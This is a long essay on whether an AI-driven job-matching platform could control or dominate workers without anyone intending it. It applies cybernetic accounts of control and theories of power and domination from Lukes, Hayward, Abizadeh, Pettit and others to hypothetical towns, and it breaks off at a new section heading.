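# Control Without Intent: Whether an AI-Driven System Can Rule a Population When Nobody Means It To

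## Intent, structure and emergence as three sources of control

Control without intent is the idea that a system can steer what a population does without anyone intending it to. Social theorists have long disagreed about whether markets, customs and class relations can hold power over people, or only people and their organisations can. The same question now arises for programs that learn from data and select which job advert, news item or loan offer a person sees. These programs are designed to increase a number, such as clicks or completed sales, and people adjust their behaviour in response. If these adjustments add up to something that looks like rule, it can be hard to identify who is ruling.

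Power over people is the capacity to affect what they do, want or are able to do. It can go unused, as when a landlord could evict a tenant but never does. Acting with intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome. When people talk about control, they usually assume both power and an intent to use it, so the word is harder to apply when the effects occur but nobody intends them.

### One town, three histories

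In a hypothetical town, most people find work through a single job-matching platform. Before the platform arrived, about thirty in every thousand workers quit their jobs in a typical month. Two years later, the rate has fallen to about five and stays there, though pay and conditions are no better. Several quite different chains of events could have caused this drop.

In the manager's town, a manager at the platform company wants workers to stop quitting, because employers pay higher fees for staff who stay. She has the software push anyone who left a job in the past year to the bottom of the search results. She checks the number of people who quit each month and increases the penalty whenever it rises. She is also the principal, meaning the software exercises its power on her behalf and at her direction.

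In the employers' town, nobody at the company thinks about whether workers can quit. Local firms write their own hiring rules for their own reasons. A bakery will not interview people with a gap in their work history, a warehouse wants a reference from the last employer, and a care home pays its bonus only after twelve months. No single rule would keep a worker in a bad job, but dozens are in force and the platform shows every work history to every firm, so a worker who quits has almost nowhere to go. These rules are part of the town's social structure, meaning the lasting rules, norms, roles and distributions of resources within which people choose. Structural power is power that comes from such a structure, and writers differ over who or what holds it. Some would say the set of rules holds it, while others would say it belongs to someone placed within the rules, such as an employer who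 can pay less because the staff cannot leave.

In the ranking town, the company trains a ranking system to raise the number of contracts that workers complete. Nobody writes a rule about quitting, but people who have quit before complete fewer contracts, so the system ranks them lower. Workers learn from each other that those who quit stop getting offers, so they don't quit. This outcome is emergent, meaning that many separate actions produce a pattern that nobody involved planned. A traffic jam is also emergent, since no driver intends it. The essay *Image of Control (II)* retells the sociologist James Beniger's example of rush-hour traffic, where a collective pattern arises from commuters who each pursue a goal and get in one another's way.

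Emergence and structure can both explain the same pattern, because emergence describes how it came about and structure describes the limits it now places on people's choices. In the employers' town, the combined effect of the rules emerged without a plan and then became a lasting condition of working life.

### Influence, control and domination

Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, reports an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone waving his arms in a road junction influences the traffic by causing chaos, but a police officer who makes similar gestures controls it, because her influence imposes a pattern. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, also separates causation from control, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A gunner causes the whole path of a shell but cannot correct it after firing, whereas the pilot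 of a remote-controlled aircraft can keep correcting its course.

Control here means steering people's conduct or options towards certain states, and back to them after a disturbance. It is stronger than influence and needs stronger evidence. An investigator can show that the platform influences quitting with a sound comparison, perhaps with a similar town that has no platform, but to show control she needs to see what happens after a disturbance. Suppose a factory opens outside the platform and offers a third more pay, and quitting jumps from five per thousand to twenty. If the platform controls quitting, the rate will move back towards five, and the investigator should be able to find what brings it back, whereas under mere influence the rate might settle anywhere. One recovery could be luck, so she would want to see several, after different kinds of shock.

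People are dominated when they are subject to power they cannot check, and philosophers dispute whether domination requires a dominator. The quit rate is poor evidence for or against domination. An investigator would instead ask whether workers can see their ranking, appeal against it, move to another platform, or vote or sue to change the rules. If workers owned the platform and voted on the penalty for quitting, it might control quitting without dominating anyone. An owner who could shut any worker out of the labour market may dominate the town even if he has never done so and does not steer anyone's behaviour.

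### Steering without a mind

The argument that steering does not require a mind goes back to wartime engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, to an account of purpose that covers both machines and animals. In this account, an object behaves purposefully, in the strict sense, when the gap between its present state and a goal governs what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal from the goal cuts back any output that would overshoot it. Their example was a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock does not qualify, even though its maker had a purpose,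 because its own movement does not tend towards a final state.

A thermostat is a more domestic case. It measures the room's temperature, compares the reading with the temperature on the dial, and turns the difference into heat, which shrinks the difference. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, sets out the general model in two equations, which in simplified form are:

output = O × (r − p)

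p = F × output + d

Here p is the measured temperature, r is the setting on the dial, and d is the disturbance, which in this case is the temperature the room would have without heating. O is how strongly the heater responds to an error, and F is how much each unit of output warms the room. Both equations hold at once, and solving them together, with G standing for O × F, gives:

p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)

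Set the dial to 20 degrees and let G be 19. If the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the heated room settles at 19.5. If a cold spell takes the unheated figure down to 0, the room settles at 19.0. A ten-degree disturbance has moved the room by half a degree. (Many real thermostats simply switch on and off, but the principle is the same.)

Nothing in that loop believes or wants anything. But someone set the dial and someone launched the torpedo, so these examples show only that the loop itself can work without a mind. Body temperature regulation is a better example, because the mechanism evolved and had no designer. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) treats it as a standard case of biological regulation.

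A harder problem is that very many things return to a state after being disturbed. Weinberger takes an example from a 1994 paper by Iwasaki and Simon, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water presses harder on the drain and leaves faster, so the depth settles where outflow equals inflow, and it settles there again if someone tips in a bucket of water. That is negative feedback, yet few people would say that a bathtub controls its depth. Weinberger concludes that negative feedback does not distinguish the Watt governor, the nineteenth-century regulator of steam engines, from simpler processes that stabilise themselves. The governor matches the steam supply to the engine's workload. Textbooks often suggest that it also holds the engine's speed constant, but the speed falls a little as the workload rises, much as the room in the earlier example was slightly cooler during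 the cold spell.

Several writers have proposed further requirements for a controller. Marken, borrowing a test from the psychologist William James, requires that it vary its means to reach a fixed end. A card placed in front of a magnet stops iron filings for good, whereas Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Marken complains that the 1943 paper took goal-directed movement as sufficient for purpose. The complaint seems fair against the paper's looser definition, which counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, but less fair against its stricter definition, which is based on feedback. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what separates optimisation from other physical processes, proposes another test, which is whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. A robot carrying a vase passes because altering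 a few memory cells changes the destination, while a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fails.

The manager's town passes every one of these tests. She watches the count, changes her methods when they stop working, and could aim at a different figure tomorrow. The employers' town is harder to classify. After the factory opens, quitting jumps. Then the factory fills its posts, the remaining leavers are turned away, others see this and stay in their jobs, and the figure drifts back to five. As with the bathtub, nobody corrected it. Weinberger describes a real pattern like this in road planning. A new lane on a congested road makes driving easier, which draws more drivers until the road is congested again. Nobody aims at congestion, and there is no setting that would make traffic return to a different level. Anyone who says that the employers' rules control the workers must either accept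 that self-restoring patterns like these count as control, or find something in the rules that does the correcting.

Some definitions rule out the employers' town from the start. Beniger defines control as "purposive influence toward a predetermined goal", in the wording given by Vasiliev in *Social formations in technology. Part 1. Control Revolution*, and Beniger (1986) treats purposive activity as goal-directed by definition. Requiring purpose keeps out bathtubs and traffic jams, but it can also settle the question of control without intent by choice of words. Control without intent is a contradiction if "purpose" means an aim in somebody's mind, but not if a stored target is enough, as in a thermostat. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a 1996 reference entry, goes further. It says that a typical controller has an identifiable part holding the goal, but it also allows for a goal "dissolved"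 in the system as a whole. It acknowledges that this includes systems most people would not call control.

### Optimisers and objective functions

An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever raises, or in some cases lowers, a numerical score called its objective function. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a program that finds the square root of two. Its score is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer and larger otherwise, so the program reduces it. It starts with a guess of 1. The slope of the score there is −4, so a larger x would lower the score. The program therefore moves x up by a thousandth of 4, to 1.004, and repeats. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next step takes x down to 2.916, and the program gradually returns to about 1.414, recovering from the disturbance as the heated room does.

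Training a ranking system follows the same pattern, but adjusts millions of numbers instead of one. The system ranks workers, records which contracts are completed, shifts its numbers slightly in the direction that would have led to more completions, and repeats. Its engineers chose completed contracts as the score, and they could retarget the system by choosing a different one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a narrower definition, under which an optimiser must search internally through possible plans or outputs and explicitly represent its score. The training procedure is therefore an optimiser, while the trained ranking system may or may not be one. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Similarly, low quitting in the employers' town may suit the employers perfectly, but that alone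 does not show that anyone or anything was looking for it.

The ranking town also raises the question of what exactly the system controls. Its score counts completed contracts and has no term for quitting. Suppose employers began to count a contract as complete after one month. Workers could then leave in week five without lowering the score, and the penalty for leaving would fade over successive rounds of training. The system would still steer towards completed contracts while quitting rose. Keeping workers in place was a by-product of raising the score, and it depended on how contracts happened to work. The difference may have mattered little to workers while that link held, but it matters a great deal to an investigator, because the way to find out what a system controls is to see which quantity recovers after a disturbance. Whether this kind of steering amounts to an intention is contested.

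### Intending, foreseeing, risking and causing

Suppose the manager in the ranking town approves the switch to a score based on completed contracts. She intends the fall in quitting if she approves the switch in order to keep workers where they are, whether she wants that for its own sake or only as a means to higher fees. A rough test is whether her plan would have failed if people had kept quitting as before. She merely foresees the fall if an analyst has told her it will happen and she expects it, but the launch would have succeeded without it. If she knows that quitting might fall and goes ahead without checking, she takes a risk. If the possibility never occurred to her and nothing in front of her suggested it, she has only caused the fall.

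The workers' position may be identical in all four cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what she knew, which tests she ordered, and how she reacted to the numbers. Her state of mind can also change while the software stays the same, so control that began without intent can become intentional. She may cause the fall unknowingly in January and read about it in a report in June. If she then turns down a cheap fix because low quitting has become good for business, she is keeping quitting low on purpose.

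### What "without intent" can mean

The question of whether an AI-driven system can rule a population without anyone intending it involves three conditions that are easy to confuse.

The most demanding sense of "no intent" is that nobody whose actions produced the outcome was trying to bring anything about. The regulation of body temperature meets this condition. No job platform could, because people built the platform for a reason, firms write rules for reasons, and workers stay in their jobs to keep an income. If the question meant this, the answer would trivially be no for any system that people build and use.

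The question concerns cases where nobody intends to control the population. The people involved have aims, such as higher fees, reliable bakers or a steady wage, but none of them acts in order to steer the population. The employers' town meets this condition, and so does the ranking town as long as nobody there wants workers held in place. "Nobody" has to cover organisations as well as individuals, because a company may be a group agent, an organisation structured so that it can hold and act on its own aims, and it might intend something that no single employee does. "Nobody" also has to cover machines, if machines can have intentions.

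To say that nobody can identify an intent is to describe what outsiders can find out. Someone may have intended the outcome without leaving a record, or a company may hold the evidence and refuse to release it. In the employers' town, one large firm might have drafted the model hiring rules that all the others copied, knowing what effect they would have in combination. From outside, that town could look the same for years as one where nobody intended the outcome. A failed search for a culprit therefore does not establish that there was none, and its weight as evidence depends on how much of the record the searchers could see.

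## The view that only agents hold power

Many theorists would defend the assumption that there is a culprit to find, because they think power always belongs to an agent, meaning a person or organisation that can act on its beliefs and desires. In their view, rules, markets and software may help an agent to hold power but cannot hold any themselves. These theorists disagree about how much the agent has to intend, know or do, so they would judge the ranking town differently.

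### Power as intended effects

The strictest version goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1938 defined power as the production of intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong adapted this in 1979, defining power as the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. By his definition, someone can have power without using it.

The case for including intention is that most of the ways people affect one another have nothing to do with power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by someone who sees it. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power over the thief. Similarly, a would-be leader who orders people to march and is loudly refused has caused the refusal but has not exercised power. Something has to connect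 the outcome to what the agent wanted, and intention is the obvious candidate.

On Wrong's definition, nobody in the ranking town has power over quitting, because nobody meant to change it. The company has power only over the number of completed contracts. But the definition gives strange results in other cases. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes investors whose decisions eliminate the jobs of people they have never heard of. If power covers only intended and foreseen effects, an investor can reduce his power over those people by knowing less about them.

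### Able to act otherwise

The sociologist Steven Lukes holds that only agents have power, but that they need not intend its effects. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, he argues that agents can also hold power they never use and power that works through their failure to act. They must, however, be able to act otherwise. Someone whose circumstances leave only one possible course is passing on a constraint, and Lukes would call that person powerless.

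Only some failures to act can count as power, or everyone would be powerful through the countless things they fail to do. Lukes and Haglund count a failure to act as power only if acting was feasible and the agent could be held responsible for not acting. Their example is the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

Responsibility is also Lukes's main reason for tying power to agents. He starts from the philosopher Peter Morriss's question of what people need a concept of power for. Morriss answered that they want to know who can get things done, whom to hold responsible, and how far a society leaves its members free from the power of others. Lukes thinks each of these aims requires distinguishing what agents can do from the arrangements they work within, and that without this distinction powerful people could escape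 their responsibilities by "blaming the system".

His example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Senior Pentagon officials hesitated to send combat troops, on the grounds that the constitution made state and local officials the first responders. A sheriff in Michigan, whose governor had asked him to wait for formal requests, sent help anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because a sheriff sending a search and rescue team is in a different position from a defence secretary sending an army. But it is the right kind of evidence, because it shows that someone under a similar rule treated it as one he could break.

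Lukes admits that judgements about whether someone could have acted otherwise are often contentious. Suppose an engineer at the job platform could change the ranking tonight but would lose her job tomorrow. Some people would say she has power over the workers, and others would say only her employer does. Hayward objects that Lukes's approach leaves out harms such as segregated housing when they arise from many uncoordinated choices. Lukes agrees that these harms need a structural explanation, but would not call the structure powerful.

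### The godfather who never asks

Abizadeh, a political theorist, goes further than Lukes and argues that an agent can wield power without intentionally doing anything. He focuses on agents' power to get what they might want, and he sets out three tests.

The welcome test can be applied after an event, by checking whether the agent favoured the outcome, or before it, by checking whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. On the second version, someone can hold power they do not want. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wished to.

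The intentional action test is whether the outcome came about through things the agent did on purpose. The linkage test is whether the agent intended those acts at least partly because it favoured the outcome. Abizadeh calls power "agential" if it meets all three tests.

The linkage test does not require an agent to intend the outcome. One of Abizadeh's cases is a film mogul who uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. This has two unintended by-products, a culture of deference on his film sets and, years later, his own imprisonment. Abizadeh says that the mogul exercises power in producing the deference, but not the imprisonment, because he favours the deference as part of a general preference for subordinating women, and that preference explains his conduct. An agent can also pass the test by favouring a whole package of results along with her own efficacy in producing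 it. Abizadeh applies this to ruthless industrial "disrupters", who want to muck around and see what happens.

Abizadeh's central case meets only the welcome test. A mafia godfather's henchmen know his aims so well that they anticipate his wishes. When a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him. He would have wanted this done, and if he had wanted something else, they would have done that instead. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power because the godfather elicits the killing without acting.

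One might object that the henchmen fear the godfather's revenge, so his power rests on what he has done or would do. Abizadeh answers with a variant in which the godfather is old and bedridden and can no longer have disloyal men killed. His gang has wiped out its rivals, and his men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine doing anything else. Nobody fears him, but outcomes still follow his wishes.

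Abizadeh calls an agent's elicitory power structural when it comes from the agent's position in a social structure. The agent holds this power, not the structure. For instance, the owner of a giant corporation may never speak to a minister, but the government keeps corporate taxes low because it knows anyone in his position would move the business to wherever taxes were lowest.

### Power or luck

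The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding say more simply that people who get what they want without doing anything are lucky. In Barry's terms, as Lukes and Haglund set them out, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Suppose a bakery owner wants the council to scrap a parking charge. If the chance of that is 70 per cent when she does nothing and 80 per cent when she lobbies, her luck is 0.7 and her decisiveness is 0.1. She will probably get her way, but mostly because other people want the same thing. Her power depends on how much opposition she could overcome if they did not.

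Dowding adds that luck can be systematic, because the structure of society lets some groups get what they want without acting. In an interview with Boag, he said that people who get what they want but have very few resources are, in his terms, just lucky. He counts capitalists among the systematically lucky, but allows that they may be powerful as well, which can be tested by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. He also warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring from some people's powerlessness that powerful people must be stopping them. Workers, for example, may fail to organise simply because each would rather leave the effort to others.

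Dowding and Abizadeh test for power differently. Dowding keeps the agent's wishes fixed, changes everyone else's, and checks whether the agent could still succeed by acting. If the henchmen stopped wanting to serve the bedridden godfather, he could do nothing about it, so by this test he is lucky. Abizadeh changes the agent's own wishes and checks whether outcomes follow. He agrees that some beneficiaries are merely lucky, such as a householder with clean running water, because the pipes would still deliver water if she came to prefer kombucha.

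Abizadeh seems to have the better argument about the godfather. A detective who wanted to know whose wishes decided who got killed would learn more from his thought experiment than from Dowding's. He is less convincing about a small business owner who can't move for family reasons. Taxes are low because hundreds of other owners would leave if taxes rose, and the owner who can't move benefits too. Abizadeh says this owner has power, because if the economy changed so that small firms needed better-educated workers, he and the others would all prefer higher taxes and the government would raise them. But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. His wishes match the outcome because they match the other owners' wishes, and "luck" seems a better word for that. Abizadeh himself suspects that it would be inappropriate to resent someone in this position, though others might still ask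 him to help prevent the harm.

Barry (2002) argues in *Capitalists rule ok?* that owners of capital have power over government even if nobody sees them do anything, so they are not all merely lucky. He reasons that any account that gives voters power over politicians, and consumers power over producers, must also give owners of capital power over government. Voters don't have to threaten politicians to get their attention.

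Lukes and Haglund object to the idea of systematic luck because a steady pattern of advantage needs an explanation and "luck" does not supply one. This is partly a dispute about the word, since Dowding does attribute the advantage to positions in the social structure. Their point about history is stronger. In the United States, weak legal protection against being fired has made organising risky, and companies have used the leeway this gives them, even though workers' failure to organise may look like nobody's doing today. Before calling the employers in the hypothetical town lucky, we would need to know who shaped the rules they benefit from and whether anyone has punished workers who tried to change them.

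### Domination by a hands-off master

Republican theorists (the name is unrelated to the American party) define freedom as not living at another's mercy. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

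Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because he permits it, so he dominates her even though he has not interfered. He need not want to dominate her, and he may dislike the arrangement. Domination therefore requires an agent but not intent. Promises of good behaviour do not help either. The political theorist Frank Lovett, who has developed the theory alongside Pettit, denies that the powerful can even reduce domination by regulating themselves, since they still hold the power.

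One objection is that this makes domination too common, because almost anyone could interfere with somebody. Pettit answers that domination of a person, as opposed to a single choice, concerns the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. People need enough protection in those choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides much of this protection, and social norms can provide some.

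### The coalition problem

The same worry is harder to answer for groups. Dowding points out that for any individual, some coalition of other people could stop her from doing what she wants. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, everybody is dominated all the time, and there is no point in complaining about it.

Christian List and Pettit replied in 2011 that a collection of people dominates someone only if it is a group agent. A group agent needs shared beliefs, attitudes and intentions, and some organisation for acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a professor and a class. The students could drive the professor out of the room if they all chose to, but an ordinary class has no organisation for doing so. An agreement to act after the next unexpected quiz would change that.

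Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this reply will not work for republicans, who believe that a government dominates its citizens unless they can resist it. Crowds protesting against a government are usually not a group agent, so republicans must accept that people can hold power together without being one. But a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to overpower any individual. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject the charge that the theory therefore defeats itself.

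Lovett's later notion of a latent team offers a reply to Simpson's objection. A latent team is a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to, because of their particular situation. In the encyclopedia's example, a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners have never met and have agreed on nothing, but each can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. The professor's students have no such expectation of one another. The force of Simpson's objection then depends on what citizens are ready to do together. They may be ready to resist a coup but not to persecute a neighbour, although in many towns in the past they were ready to do both.

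In the employers' town, each firm has its own hiring rule for its own reasons, so the firms are not a group agent. Whether they are a latent team depends on what would happen if a worker organised a boycott of the bakery. Together they dominate her if the warehouse and the care home would refuse to hire her and each firm could count on the others to do the same, but not if each would go on applying its own rule as before. An investigator could look for evidence in how the firms have treated past troublemakers.

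### What structures do on this view

The restaurant example depends on norms about who belongs in expensive restaurants, so one might ask why the norms themselves do not dominate the homeless man. Republicans such as Pettit and Lovett reply that being dominated means having a master, which a norm is not. Norms, laws and institutions give some people power over others, as property law gives a landlord power over tenants. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan, who criticizes this position, calls it the facilitation view because it holds that structures facilitate domination but do not themselves dominate.

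The view is appealing partly because a charge of domination is a complaint against other people. Bad weather can ruin a farmer without dominating her. Unlike the weather, though, social structures are things people make and can change, so a defender of the facilitation view has to explain why they too are not a proper target of the complaint. The usual answer is that a complaint needs someone who could respond to it, and only agents can respond.

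### The bosses behind the algorithm

*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) applies the republican theory to software, using other researchers' studies of ride-hailing and food delivery. It defines algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm can instruct people without a human having to interpret or decide anything in between.

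They describe several ways the software extends managers' control. One study found that Uber showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers could not tell whether a trip was worth taking. Pricing systems change the pay for a job from moment to moment to attract workers when demand is high. Customer ratings affect rewards and dismissals, and algorithms have closed some workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision. All of these can count as interference in Pettit's sense. If a courier can accept a job, decline it or log off, and declining leads to worse offers later, the company has replaced one of her options with a worse one. This is interference even if she declines anyway.

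Nevertheless, Muldoon and Raekstad attribute the domination to the owners and managers who chose the system together and keep it running, not to the algorithm. They treat this group as a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Whether an AI system could itself be such an agent is a separate question. Muldoon and Raekstad compare corporate platforms with platform co-operatives. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has its own software that matches couriers with orders and calculates routes, but the couriers own and manage the businesses. If similar software can run without anyone dominating the couriers, then the domination in the corporate case comes from who controls the software.

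The hardest case for this view is one that Muldoon and Raekstad take from the philosopher Gwilym Blunt, in which a legislator sets up an oppressive regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. They accept that this is algorithmic domination, but decline to say whether only agents can dominate. Where workplace systems come to need little or no human involvement, they would still blame the bosses, because the decision to introduce the system and keep sustaining it is what matters morally. That is persuasive for a company, where someone pays for the servers each month and could stop. It doesn't help with the dead legislator, who introduced the system but no longer sustains it. Christiaens (2024) finds both relational and structural domination on gig platforms, so even in the workplace not everyone thinks the bosses fully explain the domination.

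### Who holds power in the ranking town

On Lukes's view, the company in the ranking town has power over quitting from the start if its managers could have checked how the ranking affected people who quit and could have chosen a different score. It does not matter that they never thought about it.

Applying Abizadeh's tests requires knowing more about the managers. They launched the system intentionally, and the launch led to the fall in quitting. If they like having a settled workforce, and this preference is part of a general taste for compliant workers that led them to choose the score, they exercised agential power over quitting. They may also have done so if they wanted to disrupt the labour market and favoured whatever resulted. If they neither knew nor cared, they did not exercise power in producing this fall, though they still have the power to reverse it.

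The employers did nothing to the ranking, but the penalty for quitting would fade if employers in general came to prefer one-month contracts. The outcome therefore follows their shared wishes, and Abizadeh could say that they hold structural power over it. A single bakery that changed its mind would make almost no difference, so it is in the same position as the immobile business owner, and Dowding would call it lucky.

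On Pettit's theory, the company dominates its workers in their access to jobs if no law, union or appeal process restrains its managers, who know that they can push any worker down the rankings. This would be true even if quitting had never changed. But Pettit also requires that a dominator be aware of its power to interfere. Someone who does not know that they have the means to interfere is, strictly, unable to do so. Managers who do not know that their ranking penalises quitting therefore do not yet dominate workers in the choice to quit. They begin to do so when they read a report about the penalty, although nothing has changed for the workers.

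This result is awkward because managers could avoid dominating workers in this respect by never commissioning the report. Lukes and Haglund ask, rhetorically, whether someone's power extends only as far as their knowledge, and the question applies to the managers as much as to the investor. Their answer fits the ranking town better, because the managers built the system and can inspect and retrain it. The managers' ignorance therefore looks more like a failure to use their power than a lack of it.

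This assumes that someone at the company could change the score. Suppose instead that every rival platform ranks workers in the same way, and that any company that stopped would lose its employers within weeks and close. By Lukes's standard, the managers might then be powerless, because they would be passing on a constraint they could not change. Someone looking for an agent who holds power would have to look beyond the company, to the employers acting together or to legislators who could set rules for every platform. If none of them could act either, Lukes would have to say that nobody holds power over the workers, however little choice the workers have.

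## The view that social structures hold power of their own

Workers who have little choice and nobody to blame for it are like a tenant farmer in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A man on a tractor has come to knock down the farmer's house, and the farmer threatens to shoot him. The driver answers that he would lose his job if he refused, and that another driver would soon take his place. His orders come from the bank, which has been told by people in the East to make the land profitable or the bank will be closed. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver says that maybe there is nobody. Hayward and Lukes end their dialogue with this scene. Lukes would keep looking for someone who could have acted otherwise. Hayward is one of several theorists who think the farmer may be subject to power even if no such person can be found.

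These theorists disagree about what holds the power. Some say institutions or markets do, while others say people can be subject to power that no person or thing holds.

### Segregated housing after the segregators

In many older American cities, poor and black residents struggle to find decent homes they can afford. Individuals clearly cause some of this, as when a landlord turns away black tenants. Hayward is interested in how much of the problem would remain if no landlord did so.

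Her history begins with the Federal Housing Administration, a New Deal agency that insured home loans. Its programme lowered deposits and interest rates and lengthened repayment periods, which let many white working-class and middle-class families buy their first home. The agency rated a property favourably only if the neighbourhood was racially segregated, and it recommended covenants to keep it segregated. Up to the early 1960s it insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Hayward accepts that the usual picture of power fits this stage reasonably well, since identifiable officials were limiting what black families could do. But the programme also gave white owners new interests to protect, because the value of their homes was now tied up in racially exclusive areas.

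Meanwhile, factories automated or moved away, and middle-class white families left for the suburbs and for newer cities in the West and Southwest, seeking good public services and low taxes. Their departure shrank the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable housing. Nobody coordinated these movements. American suburbs make their own land-use rules and spend their taxes on their own residents, so a suburb that bans apartment blocks keeps out anyone who needs to rent. An official who wanted to lift the ban would have to persuade the suburb's current voters while competing with neighbouring suburbs for businesses and wealthy residents.

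By 2008, when Hayward was writing, no government agency discriminated in mortgage lending, but the inequality remained. She argues that people who study power should include constraints like these when they are significant, unequal, social in origin and possible to remedy. Her remedies include limiting the suburbs' autonomy and changing how courts handle discrimination. Under Chief Justice Earl Warren, the Supreme Court could order a remedy on evidence of a discriminatory pattern, but under his two successors it required proof that a public body had intended to discriminate.

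Hayward argues that suburban zoning rules can have power over poor families without determining their lives. Some of these families do find good homes, but a bigoted landlord does not determine his tenants' lives either. They can look elsewhere, trick him or campaign for a new law, and we still say he has power over them because he narrows their options in a way that could be avoided. Zoning rules do the same. This argument seems right, and it removes one reason for treating people and rules differently.

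Her history is less useful as evidence of control. The pattern outlived the policy, so something other than the original officials must be sustaining it. But houses and family wealth last for decades, so the pattern might just be slow to fade. Better evidence would be a suburb that opened up to poorer tenants and then gradually closed to them again, with an account of what caused the reversal.

### Blaming the system, or excusing it

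Lukes accepts a structural explanation for uncoordinated movements like these, but argues that people can criticise or change the structure without calling it powerful. Hayward's own remedies depend on people acting together, which Lukes counts as agents using their power. He adds that someone who could help solve a problem is to that extent responsible for it, and therefore powerful, even if they did not cause it.

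Housing in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina illustrates Lukes's worry about "blaming the system". Two years after the flood, rents had nearly doubled. The city's housing authority approved demolishing 4,000 damaged public housing units, and its replacement plans included many homes that the previous residents could not afford. The federal emergency agency said it would close its trailer camps, and its spokesman said individuals were responsible for finding suitable housing. The director of a coalition of homelessness charities replied that the government was shirking its responsibility, because faulty federal levees had caused most of the destruction of affordable housing. *Time* magazine's cover had called the disaster a "system failure", a phrase that Lukes thinks helps individual officials avoid answering for specific decisions.

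Hayward grants that people can use talk of structures to avoid responsibility in this way, but she thinks they can also do it by insisting that only agents have power. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended the division of cities into many small municipalities because it let people move to whichever one offered the taxes and services they preferred. A modern follower could add that any resulting inequality is an unintended product of many separate choices, so nobody has done anything wrong and nothing needs to change. Hayward's answer draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people can share political responsibility for outcomes without being at fault.

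By the end, Hayward and Lukes agree about who is suffering and that things could be different. They also agree that people can be politically responsible for a harm they are not to blame for. They still disagree about whether rules and institutions, as well as the people who act within them, are sources of power. Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "power", but the choice has practical effects. Defenders of a zoning rule can expect to have to justify it if it counts as a form of power, whereas few people ask for background conditions to be justified. A problem with Lukes's usage is that it settles a question about the world by definition, since no structure could ever have power over a population, however tightly it confined people.

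### Tactics with authors and strategies without

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault described how people's purposeful actions could add up to power that nobody directs. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he calls power relations "intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because people always exercise power with some aim, which they often state openly at the local level. He calls them nonsubjective because nobody decides on the overall strategy. Local tactics link up, spread and come to depend on one another until they form a system whose logic an observer can understand, although nobody invented it. Foucault advises against looking for a headquarters, whether in the state, the ruling class or the people who make the main economic decisions.

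One of his examples is how European households and schools began to monitor children's sexual behaviour in the eighteenth century. Parents, nurses, servants, teachers and doctors all took part. At first, doctors advised parents about the child, but in the nineteenth century psychiatrists who examined children began to question the sexuality of the adults. Everyone involved had aims, but it is hard to think who would have planned for families that asked for expert help to come under examination themselves.

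Foucault is hard to use in support of the view that structures hold power, because he says that power is "not an institution, and not a structure". He thinks that power has no holder at all, whether a person or a structure. He uses the word for the whole shifting situation in which unequal relations support or obstruct one another, and he expects to find resistance wherever there is power.

Calling the result a "strategy" needs justification, because an observer with hindsight can find an apparent aim in almost any pattern. The looser of the two definitions of purpose that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943 had the same problem. Foucault says that a local tactic cannot keep working unless it fits into a wider strategy, and that a strategy needs the support of local tactics. This could happen by selection, if schools and clinics copied the practices that other institutions supported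 and dropped the rest. Selection would give the strategy something like a mechanism. To confirm it, a historian would need to find cases in which one tactic failed and others changed to produce the same overall result.

### Fraser's question

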